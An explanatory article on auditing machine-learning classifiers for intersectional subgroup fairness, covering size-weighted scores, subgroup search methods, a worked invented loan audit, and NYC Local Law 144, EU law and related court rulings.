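Kearns and colleagues score each group by multiplying its gap by its share of the population. This makes the score most precise for the smallest groups, even though their rates are the least certain. In a sample of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 1% has 100 members, and its approval rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces this to a margin of about 0.001 on the score. For a group that makes up half the sample, the margin on the score is about 0.007.

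That makes the statistical guarantee possible. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the measured scores of *all* groups in the family are close to their true scores at once, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m for a sample of m people. The sample needed depends on how complicated the families of groups and classifiers are, and there is no minimum group size. Foulds and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for unweighted rates, in which m counts only that group's members, and call this "the price of protecting minority subgroups".

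A lender might have 100,000 applicants and approve 60% of them overall. One cell has 1,000 people, 1% of the total, and the lender approves 5% of them.

| | Share | Approval rate | Size-weighted score | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cell | 1% | 5% | 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 | Passes |
| Large group | 50% | 57% | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 | Fails |

The people in the small cell receive 550 fewer approvals than they would at the overall rate, yet the lender passes. Noise does not justify the pass, because the 95% interval for the cell's approval rate runs only from 3.6% to 6.4%. Uncertainty depends on the *number* of people in a group, but the weight depends on their *share*, so the weight discounts a small minority however much data there is.

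Himmelreich and colleagues say that such a test violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness should not be lower for groups such as those facing structural injustice. They also argue that it discourages data collection. If a model is right about 15% of a group and 85% of everyone, the group's score rises from 0.007 when it makes up 1% of the data to 0.14 when further collection raises its share to 20%. (Their paper misprints the 0.14 as 0.014.) Weighting by the group's share of the population instead of its share of the sample easily answers this second objection, but the first has no easy answer.

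Weighting by group size also affects training. On COMPAS, Foulds and colleagues found that penalising the size-weighted score did not improve the scores of small groups, while penalising their own ratio measure improved them for groups of all sizes, at a similar accuracy.

Molina and Loiseau suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand might still count as fair to an extent, and that a company might be able to compensate so few people directly. This is easier to accept for one company than for a whole industry, because if every lender used the same fairness test, the same people could face the discrimination it allows each time.

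The weight is a sensible way to get a reliable number from a search over very many groups, but a small minority's own rate and margin of error are a much better guide to whether that group has been treated fairly.

### When an audit finds no significant gap

An auditor who finds a 10-point shortfall in a subgroup of 50 people will report that it isn't significant. The confidence interval runs from a 24-point shortfall to a 4-point advantage, so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and severe discrimination. The auditor can show that the disparity is below 5 points only if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. At an approval rate of 50%, that requires about 385 people in the subgroup, even if the measured gap is zero.

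Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model is accurate enough for every group, and they describe two ways to assign the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that it is until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it isn't. Suppose a model is correct for 75% of the people in a group. With 50 people, the optimist accepts claims of accuracy up to 85%, and the pessimist only up to 65%. With 1,000 people, the optimist's limit falls to 77% and the pessimist's rises to 73%. Under the optimist's rule, a company with a bad model can benefit from having little data, so the pessimist's rule is safer where mistakes do serious harm.

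An auditor has several ways to narrow the interval, depending on what data exist:

- **Collect more data.** Going from 50 people to 200 cuts the margin from 14 points to 7.
- **Oversample the small cell.** A random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 people from a cell that makes up 1% of the population. Drawing 1,000 from that cell on purpose cuts the margin from 10 points to 3. The draw has to be random within the cell, and any overall rate has to be weighted back to the cell's true share.
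- **Pool several periods.** Four quarters with 50 applicants each give 200. This assumes that neither the model nor the applicants changed much, and it can dilute a harm that began last month.
- **Merge similar cells.** This helps only if the classifier treats them alike, which is often the question.

If none of these is possible, the auditor can still publish the cell's size, rate and interval, and the smallest disparity the audit could have detected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends labelling such a cell "unresolved". It adds that when someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, the evidence has to come from other sources, such as the features the model uses, how the protected attribute could affect them, and documented practice.

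## How can an auditor find the worst-treated subgroups?

When there are only a few attributes, an auditor can list every group and compute its rate. The auditor can count the groups by adding one to each attribute's number of values, multiplying the results together and subtracting one for the whole population. Two sexes, five racial categories and ten age bands make 3 × 6 × 11 − 1 = 197 groups, which fit in a spreadsheet.

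The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. In census data on California, Němeček and colleagues counted 1,229 groups with 4 attributes, 47,339 with 6 and about 56 million with 12. A program that checks a million groups a second would finish 56 million in about a minute. With 30 attributes of two values each, there are about 206 trillion groups, and the same program would need six and a half years. If an attribute is continuous, such as the percentage of Black residents in a town, the possible groups can't be listed at all. In either case, the auditor needs a way to search for the worst-treated group without checking every one.

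### Auditing as prediction

Kearns and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary machine learning problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If a simple rule can do this, it identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. The auditor doesn't need to see the classifier's other inputs or know what they are.

The toy classifier approves all Black men and all white women and nobody else. The rule "refused if a Black woman, approved otherwise" correctly predicts its decisions for everyone except white men, so it is 75% accurate. A rule that uses only race or only sex is 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss.

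The size-weighted score and the accuracy of such a rule are directly related. Suppose a group has a share s of the population and an approval rate r, and the overall approval rate is b. The rule "approved if in the group, refused otherwise" has this accuracy:

accuracy = [s × b + (1 − s)(1 − b)] + 2 × s × (r − b)

The term in square brackets is the accuracy the rule would have if group membership were unrelated to the decisions. The remaining term is twice the group's size-weighted gap. When b is 50%, the bracketed term is 50% for a group of any size, so the most accurate rule also identifies the group with the largest size-weighted gap. If the group is treated badly, r − b is negative, so the rule's accuracy falls below 50% and the opposite rule's accuracy rises above 50% by the same amount. For Black women in the toy example, s is 0.25 and r − b is −0.5, so the original rule is 25% accurate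 and its opposite is 75% accurate.

The equivalence theorem of Kearns and colleagues makes this precise, with slightly looser constants. It concerns weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats a coin toss without assuming that any rule is perfect. For classifiers that approve half of all people, and a family of groups that includes the complement of each group, the theorem has two parts:

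- **From learning to auditing.** Suppose an algorithm can find a rule with accuracy of at least 50% + γ − ε whenever some rule in the family reaches 50% + γ. Then an auditor can use it to find a group with a size-weighted score of at least (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group scores above γ.
- **From auditing to learning.** Suppose an auditor can find a group that scores at least γ/2 − ε whenever some group scores γ/2. Then a learner can use it to find a rule with accuracy of at least 50% + γ/2 − ε whenever some rule reaches 50% + γ.

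The proof follows the same steps as the formula. If a group has a large gap, the rule that marks its members predicts the decisions. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions, its accuracy must come from a gap in the group it marks or among the people outside that group. For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people with an unfavourable label.

The 50% condition matters in practice because if a lender approves 90% of applicants, the rule "everyone is approved" is 90% accurate but reveals no disparity. The auditor can avoid this by weighting the examples so that approvals and refusals have equal total weight.

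### What the hardness result means

Researchers had already shown that weak agnostic learning is computationally hard for several simple kinds of rule, including combinations such as "Black and female and over 40" and weighted sums with a threshold. Because of the equivalence, auditing for groups defined by these rules is hard too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find the violations in polynomial time on *every* possible dataset.

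The hardness result applies to the worst case as the number of attributes grows. It doesn't affect an audit of race, sex and age, where the auditor can list every group. It also doesn't mean that any particular large dataset is hard to audit. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each distribution of people separately, so a learning method that predicts the decisions well on one lender's data also works as an auditor there.

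If an audit finds a badly treated group, anyone can check the result by computing that group's rate. But an audit that finds no such group may have missed one.

### The regression heuristic

Kearns and colleagues used an auditor based on linear regression, both in their experiments and in the training game between a learner and an auditor. It subtracts the overall rate from the classifier's decision for each person, then fits a weighted sum of the protected attributes to the differences. The suspect group is either everyone whose predicted value is above zero or everyone whose predicted value is below it. This method is fast even with 18 continuous attributes.

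The heuristic's main weakness is that any violation it reports is only a lower bound on the worst one. It finds no group in the toy classifier, the example Kearns and colleagues used to introduce fairness gerrymandering, although Black women have a size-weighted score of 0.125. Neither race nor sex is related to the decisions on its own, so a regression on the two gives both a weight of zero and predicts zero for everyone. Adding the product of race and sex as another input fixes this case, but with many attributes the auditor would need a great many products.

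In the brute-force check on Communities and Crime described earlier, Kearns and colleagues defined the 400 groups by trying 400 pairs of weights for the percentages of white and Black residents. (Doubling both weights leaves a group unchanged, so there were fewer than 400 distinct groups.)

Before any fairness training, 61% of the 400 violations were above 0.02. The classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white and few Black residents. The bias had reversed by round 7 of training and again by round 13. The swings then shrank, and the violations had almost disappeared by round 1,301.

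Němeček and colleagues later compared the regression heuristic with mixed-integer optimisation, a slower method that can in principle prove that it has found the worst-treated group. They tested both on five census datasets, using the labels themselves as the decisions. When both searched among groups defined by weighted sums, the slower method consistently found notably larger violations, even though it ran out of time before it could prove that it had found the worst. An auditor using the regression heuristic could therefore miss a violation large enough to fail a classifier.

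### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, proposed a measure designed for this kind of search. It compares two sets of people, such as those a lender approved and those it refused. For each group S that fixes one or more attributes, the auditor finds the group's share of each set, and the measure is the largest difference:

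MSD = max over S of |P(S | approved) − P(S | refused)|

In the toy example, Black women are none of the approved and half of the refused, so the discrepancy is 0.5.

To find the largest difference, their program again treats auditing as prediction. It searches for the combination of attribute values that best separates people who were approved from those who were refused, giving both sets equal total weight. Each condition, such as "female", is either in the combination or not, and the optimiser can rule out many combinations without trying each one. On ten census datasets with up to 14 attributes and more than 5 billion possible groups, the program almost always found the best combination within ten minutes. It considered only groups with at least ten people in the data.

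The measure's other attraction is that the sample it needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes k, although the number of groups grows exponentially. If N is the size of the smaller set, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the true value exceeds the measured one by no more than:

4 × √((2k + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

For 95% confidence, this gives the following values of N:

| Two-valued attributes | Cells | N for a margin of 0.10 | N for a margin of 0.05 |
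|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 11,500 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19,500 | 78,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 35,500 | 142,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and in the experiments the estimates stabilised with much less data. But the drawback of this good scaling is that small groups count for less. In a later paper, Němeček and colleagues proved that a group's discrepancy equals its size-weighted score divided by b(1 − b), where b is the overall approval rate. For a given classifier, both measures therefore pick the same worst group, and both give small groups less weight. If a lender approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, that group's discrepancy is only about 0.02, which an audit with a margin of 0.05 could not distinguish from zero.

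*humancompatible.detect* (2025), an open-source toolkit, includes this search and a test for a single group that the auditor names. That test is better when the auditor already suspects harm to a small minority.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) introduces a scan for the group with the strongest evidence of bias under several fairness criteria. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) presents a method for auditors who have no record of past decisions but can send test cases to the model. Its measure keeps the sign of each gap, so the result shows which group the model favours.

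### Disadvantages that add up and disadvantages specific to a combination

Finding the worst-treated group doesn't explain why it fares badly. Compare two lenders, with equal numbers of applicants in each cell:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Lender B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Both lenders have a largest gap of 30 points and a lowest-to-highest ratio of 0.5. At Lender A, being Black lowers the rate by 10 points and being a woman lowers it by 20, and the rate for Black women is lower by the sum of the two. At Lender B, neither lowers the rate on its own, but together they lower it by 30 points.

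In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (AIES, 2025) tested whether common metrics can distinguish these cases. They created five artificial loan datasets of 10,000 people each. One had no bias, one had bias on a single attribute, one had separate race and gender biases that add up, one had bias only from the combination of race and gender, and one had both of the last two kinds. They computed four metrics: a lowest-to-highest ratio, the size-weighted score, and two ratio measures from Morina and colleagues, one comparing cells with each other and one comparing them with the whole population.

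All four metrics were near zero on the unbiased data. They were higher when biases added up than when bias came only from the combination, and highest when both were present. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to additive disadvantages than to the non-additive ones that intersectionality theory emphasises.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Kanubala and Valera coded race and gender as 0 or 1, so their "combination alone" setting changes outcomes for only one subgroup, as at Lender B. That also creates marginal gaps. At Lender B, women's overall rate is 45% and men's is 60%, but the paper's definition of purely intersectional discrimination requires both gaps to be zero. The researchers also chose the strength of each bias without a common scale for comparing them, and based the ranking on one random draw per dataset. All four metrics do detect the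 combined effect, since they rose steadily as the researchers increased its strength.

The study's other conclusion, that an auditor cannot tell from a single score where a disparity comes from, is better supported. The two lenders illustrate it without any simulation. The source of a disparity matters because the remedies differ. Lender A could correct separately for race and for sex, and its Black applicants and its women could each bring an ordinary discrimination claim. At Lender B, a general correction for women would raise white women above white men and still leave Black women behind. Kanubala and Valera note that EU and US law often doesn't accommodate claims that cannot be split into separate attributes.

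An auditor can test for this directly with the interaction contrast:

rate of Black women − rate of white women − rate of Black men + rate of white men

The interaction contrast is 30 − 40 − 50 + 60 = 0 points for Lender A and 30 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −30 points for Lender B. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of r(1 − r)/n over the four cells, where r is the rate in a cell and n is the number of people in it. Because the contrast combines four noisy rates instead of two, the auditor needs about twice as many people per cell to estimate it as precisely as a difference between two cells.

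The answer can depend on whether the auditor measures differences or ratios. In the earlier example, where each disadvantage multiplies a 90% approval rate by 0.8, the rate is 72% for people with one disadvantage and 57.6% for people with both. The contrast is 3.6 percentage points when measured in differences, but there is no effect specific to the combination when measured in ratios. The auditor should choose the scale before looking at the data. A contrast of zero also doesn't mean a lender is treating a subgroup fairly, since Black women are refused just as often at Lender A as at Lender B.

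### One audit from start to finish

The following audit uses invented data on 4,000 loan applicants. The auditor decides in advance to examine every group defined by one or more of race, sex and age. Each attribute has two values, which makes 26 groups. The auditor then randomly splits the applicants into a search half and a confirmation half, with equal numbers from each combination of race, sex and age, and sets the confirmation half aside.

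These are the approvals in the search half:

| | 40 or under | Over 40 | Both ages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 50% | 46% to 54% |
| White women | 165 of 300 | 171 of 300 | 56% | 52% to 60% |
| Black men | 114 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 58% | 53% to 63% |
| Black women | 106 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 44% | 39% to 49% |

The lender approves 53.2% of men and 51.2% of women, 53.0% of white and 51.0% of Black applicants, and 53.5% of younger and 50.9% of older applicants. The gaps are 2.0, 2.0 and 2.6 points, each smaller than its margin of error of about 4.5 points, so an audit that checked only these marginal rates would find no statistically significant gap.

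Black women's rate is 14 points below Black men's and 12 points below white women's, and their interval doesn't overlap with either group's.

The interaction test gives a contrast of 44 − 56 − 58 + 50 = −20 points, with a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval from −29 to −11. Because the interval excludes zero, separate effects of race and sex cannot account for Black women's low rate.

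**Subgroup search.** The auditor compares each of the 26 groups with everyone outside it and ranks them by the gap in standard errors. These are the top four:

| Group | Approval rate | Everyone else | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women over 40 | 35.0% | 54.1% | −5.4 |
| Black women | 44.0% | 54.3% | −3.7 |
| Black men | 58.0% | 50.8% | +2.6 |
| Black people over 40 | 47.0% | 53.5% | −2.3 |

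The problem is concentrated among older Black women. Younger Black women have an approval rate of 53%, close to the overall rate of 52.2%. The table by race and sex alone could not show this age difference.

Black women over 40 also rank first on the size-weighted score, at 0.0172, just ahead of all Black women at 0.0164. The regression heuristic would have done badly here, because it would have marked a combined group of all Black women, Black men over 40 and white women over 40. That combined group has an approval rate of 51.7% and scores 0.0024, about a seventh of the highest score.

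The 19-point gap is probably an overestimate, because the auditor picked the most extreme of 26 groups. The confirmation half wasn't used to make that choice, so it gives an unbiased estimate. In that half, the lender approved 80 of the 200 Black women over 40 (40.0%) and 965 of the other 1,800 applicants (53.6%), a gap of 13.6 points with an interval from 6 to 21. The race-and-sex contrast is −17 points, with an interval from −26 to −8. Both results remain significant after a correction for two tests.

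The auditor can now report that the lender approves Black women over 40 less often than other applicants, and that the shortfall is probably between 6 and 21 percentage points. Approval rates alone don't show whether these women were less likely to repay. If the lender has reliable repayment records, the auditor can repeat the steps with true positive rates, though each subgroup will then contain fewer applicants.

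### Searching without splitting the data

Splitting is simple but leaves only half the data for each step, which makes the margins about 40% wider. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, avoid splitting the data by estimating how much the search could exaggerate a gap. They resample the data many times, measure how far each group's gap moves from its original value, adjust for group size, and keep only the largest movement in each resample. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margins for all groups at once. In large samples, these margins remain valid for whichever group looks worst.

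An auditor can certify a group, by showing that any disparity is acceptably small, or flag it, by reporting that the disparity is too large. Wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one, so certification calls for a stricter standard. One audit of the COMPAS risk scores of 6,781 defendants examined 58 groups formed from race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, using a method that limits the expected share of false flags to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a method that can both certify and flag groups without resampling, which makes the computation much faster.

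### When protected attributes are missing or inferred

All these methods assume that the auditor knows each person's race, sex and age. Many companies don't record race, so an auditor may have to infer it, for instance from names and addresses. Errors in the inference usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white women and 30% of Black women, and half the women who apply are Black. Suppose also that the auditor infers race correctly for 80% of each group, whether or not they were approved. The women classified as Black are then 80% Black and 20% white, so their approval rate is 36%. The rate for those classified as white is 54%, so the 30-point gap looks like 18 points.

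Errors in inferring race and sex shrink the measured interaction more than the marginal gaps. If the auditor infers both with 80% accuracy, the errors are independent and the four cells are equal in size, each marginal gap shrinks to 0.6 times its true size, while the interaction contrast shrinks to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times. A contrast of −20 points would appear as about −7. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the estimated contrast by dividing it by 0.36, but that also makes the margin of error 2.8 times as wide.

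Errors in inferring race can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to the lender's decisions. Suppose the auditor infers race from postcodes, and the lender's model also uses postcodes. Black women who live in mostly white areas may be approved more often, and the auditor will tend to count them as white. The women the auditor counts as Black then come mainly from areas where the lender approves fewer people. To check for this, the auditor needs a sample of applicants who have stated their own race, with enough approved and refused applicants to compare.

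When some applicants leave demographic questions blank, an auditor should report a range for a group's approval rate instead of a single figure. Suppose the lender approved 70 of the 200 applicants who identified themselves as Black women over 40, and the auditor estimates that another 50 applicants in that group left a question about race, sex or age blank. If the lender refused all 50, the group's true rate is 70/250 = 28%, and if it approved all 50, the rate is 120/250 = 48%. An auditor who drops the blanks and reports 35% is assuming that the lender approved the people who didn't answer at the same rate as those who did.

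Accounting for this uncertainty is harder when searching over many subgroups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* lists uncertain or partly observed group membership as an open problem for its method. Until there is a tested solution, the auditor can run the search on people with self-reported attributes and use inferred attributes only as a secondary check.

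## Which intersections should an audit cover, and what do audit rules require?

Any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the people it got wrong if you treat them as a group, so a disparity is evidence of unfairness only if there is some other reason to care about the group it affects. Audits that combine attributes usually combine race and sex, and it isn't obvious why they should cover only those two.

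### Kong's case against parity between cells

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticises the usual definition of intersectional fairness as parity between cells. One of the philosopher's arguments concerns endless splitting:

1. Parity between cells requires a list of attributes.
2. Many attributes can affect how a model treats someone, including age, disability, first language and visa status as well as race and sex.
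3. If the auditor includes them all, the cells shrink until each holds one person. Parity between individuals has no particular connection to the treatment of women of colour.
4. If the auditor stops earlier, the stopping point is arbitrary and may leave out people who suffer harm. That repeats the fault of fairness gerrymandering.

Kong imagines a hiring program trained on 25 years of a company's records. It ranks white men above Asian women because the company hardly ever promoted Asian women. It also ranks Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees above Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The second pattern may be a coincidence, but the hiring data alone can't show whether it is.

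Part of the third premise is out of date. Kong notes that 30 two-valued attributes produce more than a billion groups and calls checking them impractical, but search programs can now handle billions of groups. The shortage of data remains, because splitting a dataset into more groups leaves fewer people in each.

The fourth premise is weaker, because people can disagree about where to stop without the stopping point being arbitrary. The company's promotion record is a reason to test Asian women separately, and nothing comparable is known about West Coast graduates. Kong is really criticising researchers who limit protection to groups large enough to measure, and that criticism is sound, because a small sample limits what an auditor can learn about a group but doesn't make the group matter less.

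Kong argues that testing only the attributes that the law protects would stop the splitting but leave out people whom the law does not yet protect, and points out that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new. Some groups are also missing from the data. Operators of airport body scanners must choose "male" or "female", and one nonbinary traveller described setting off the alarm either way. An auditor can't compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if nobody recorded who they were, so complaints are a better source of evidence here.

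Kong also argues that intersectionality theory is about racism and sexism working together, and that sorting people by two labels misses this. Face recognition did badly on Black women partly because the training images included few of them. That shortage resulted from the assumptions of the people who collected the images and the lack of Black women among the developers. Equalising the error rates would not remove those causes.

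Foulds and colleagues, whose work Kong criticises, do start from "interlocking systems of power and oppression", and they chose parity because they believe those systems produced the differences between groups. Kong's argument is a good reason not to treat an audit as a remedy, but counting errors by cell is still useful, because Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the problem that way.

### Is equality the right target?

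Kong also argues that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. By one estimate, only about 40 Black women had earned a philosophy PhD in the US by 2016. Kong thinks fairness may therefore require admitting two or all three of the women.

This replaces a definite target with an indefinite one, since the university can't tell from the argument which rate is right. The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions is also a legal obstacle. But the example does show a limit of selection rates, which cover only people who applied and so can't show that a field has discouraged Black women from applying.

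Wang and colleagues' measure is closer to Kong's concern. They ranked groups by how often their members had the favourable label in the data, then by the model's true positive rate for each group. The two rankings were highly correlated, even for models trained with fairness constraints. Measuring only the largest gap between groups would miss this, because the gap is the same size whether the model preserves the existing order or reverses it.

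Himmelreich and colleagues argue instead that when groups are split finely enough, the usual fairness measures report noise. These measures treat each group's measured rate as exact, but in a group of one, a model's measured accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. The researchers suggest accounting for this uncertainty and replacing equality with sufficiency, which requires the model to work well enough for every group. The required level is the same for all groups, so making the model worse for white men can't improve its score.

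A sufficiency standard can allow large gaps between groups. If the required accuracy is 70%, a model that is right about 99% of white men and 71% of Black women passes. The standard is also hard to apply to selection rates, because no particular rate is "enough" when 500 people apply for one job.

Himmelreich and colleagues leave open which groups matter morally, but their experiments show why someone has to decide. In one survey dataset, they crossed sex, age and ethnic origin, then applied the "pessimist's" rule, which presumes a model inadequate until the data show otherwise. The result was determined by a group of one, a Hawaiian girl under 18, for whom the formula's lower limit on the model's accuracy was −11%. Under that rule, almost any model will fail if the auditor keeps dividing people into smaller groups.

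The reason for testing a group therefore has to come from outside the statistics, such as the law, a history of discrimination or complaints. Auditors can then search more broadly for harms that nobody expected. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker on what happens without such a search: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

### New York City's Local Law 144

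Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools audited for bias every year. *Null Compliance*, a study of the law, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the calculations an audit must include in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

The auditor computes a selection rate for each category, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. This is done separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories come from a federal reporting form with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, which makes 14 combinations.

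The rule sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination law still applies.

Here is an invented audit with only two racial categories:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 304 | 50.7% | 1.00 |
| Women | 600 | 280 | 46.7% | 0.92 |
| White | 800 | 408 | 51.0% | 1.00 |
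| Black | 400 | 176 | 44.0% | 0.86 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 0.96 |
| White women | 400 | 208 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 104 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 72 | 36.0% | 0.69 |

The tool passes the common 0.8 standard by sex and by race but fails it for Black women. Their selection rate is 15 percentage points below everyone else's, a gap of about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

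The city's worked example has the same pattern. The lowest ratio by sex is 0.98 and the lowest by race is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. There are only 17 women in that group, so selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

The example also gives a 50% selection rate for Hispanic applicants overall, which must be a mistake because it is higher than the rates for both Hispanic men (43.9%) and Hispanic women (43.2%). Combining the two groups gives 43.5%, so the ratio for Hispanic applicants should be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

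### What the city's audits can miss

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the auditor could drop three of the 14 combinations, including Native American women. The employer must still publish the auditor's reason, along with the category's number of applicants and selection rate, from which a reader can work out the missing ratio.

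Like the size-weighted score, this threshold can miss a group with plenty of data. In a vendor's pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,999 people, even though the margin of error on their selection rate is only about 2 percentage points. In the city's other example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must calculate ratios for groups of only four people.

Small groups can also make a fair tool look unfair. If each of the 14 combinations had 50 applicants and a true selection rate of 50%, the lowest impact ratio would typically be about 0.6.

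The audit doesn't cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. In the previous section's invented loan audit, the harm fell mainly on Black women over 40. A table like the city's would have given Black women a ratio of 0.76 but couldn't have shown that age mattered. The broad categories also hide differences, since "Asian" covers groups as different as Hmong and Japanese applicants, and "two or more races" covers people with little in common. The city's example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed.

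Selection rates don't show whether a tool rejects qualified people from one group more often than from another. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Even if those shares are equal, an employer who interviews only the top tenth of scorers could interview the groups at very different rates.

**Pooled data.** An audit may combine several employers' records. An employer may rely on such an audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a disparity through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Buyl and De Bie give the classic example of the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973, even though most of the departments they show accepted women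 at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

The same effect can hide harm to Black women:

| | Black women | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 36 of 80 (45%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 3 of 20 (15%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 39 of 100 (39%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.98 |

Black women do worse at both employers, but they apply mostly to the one that selects more people, so the pooled rates are almost equal.

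### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest may be exempt, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool meets this test, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

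Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law.

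The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the review found inaccuracies in the city's checks on employers and problems in how it handled complaints.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

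### The four-fifths guideline and the courts

The 0.8 standard, also called the four-fifths rule, comes from employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

The guideline compares the sexes with each other and racial or ethnic groups with each other. In 1979, in official answers to common questions, the agencies said employers didn't have to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to harm a subgroup, though if a subgroup appeared to be excluded, that could still suggest discrimination.

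That guess may have been reasonable for a written test. It is less safe for a program that a vendor has adjusted to pass separate checks by race and by sex, because the adjustment can create disparities that cancel out in those checks.

Federal support for this approach has weakened. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, and an impact ratio measures that difference.

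American courts have disagreed about combined claims since *DeGraffenreid*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., worried, like the critics of intersectionality Kong discusses, that subgroups could multiply without end, so it limited combined claims to two characteristics. Under that limit, the Black women over 40 in the loan audit could not have based a claim on race, sex and age together.

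*Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack Hospitality* (2020) is more useful for statistical audits, because it concerned disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. The Tenth Circuit allowed women over 40 to claim that a casino's layoffs had harmed them as older women. Such a claim compares them with men over 40. Local Law 144 compares each combination of race and sex with the one that has the highest selection rate, so the same data can give a different ratio in court than in a published audit.

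The EU's highest court took a narrower view in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a case about a gay man's pension. It held that if a rule did not discriminate by age or by sexual orientation alone, it could not discriminate by the two combined. A court that applied this reasoning to the toy classifier would find no discrimination against Black women.

### The EU AI Act and US state laws

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The article also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Buyl and De Bie had noted a similar provision in the original proposal.

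Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention combinations of attributes, and it sets no measure or threshold. A provider could read "biases" to include those against combined groups, but nothing in the article requires it to publish a rate for each group. Under the Act as adopted, these duties would apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

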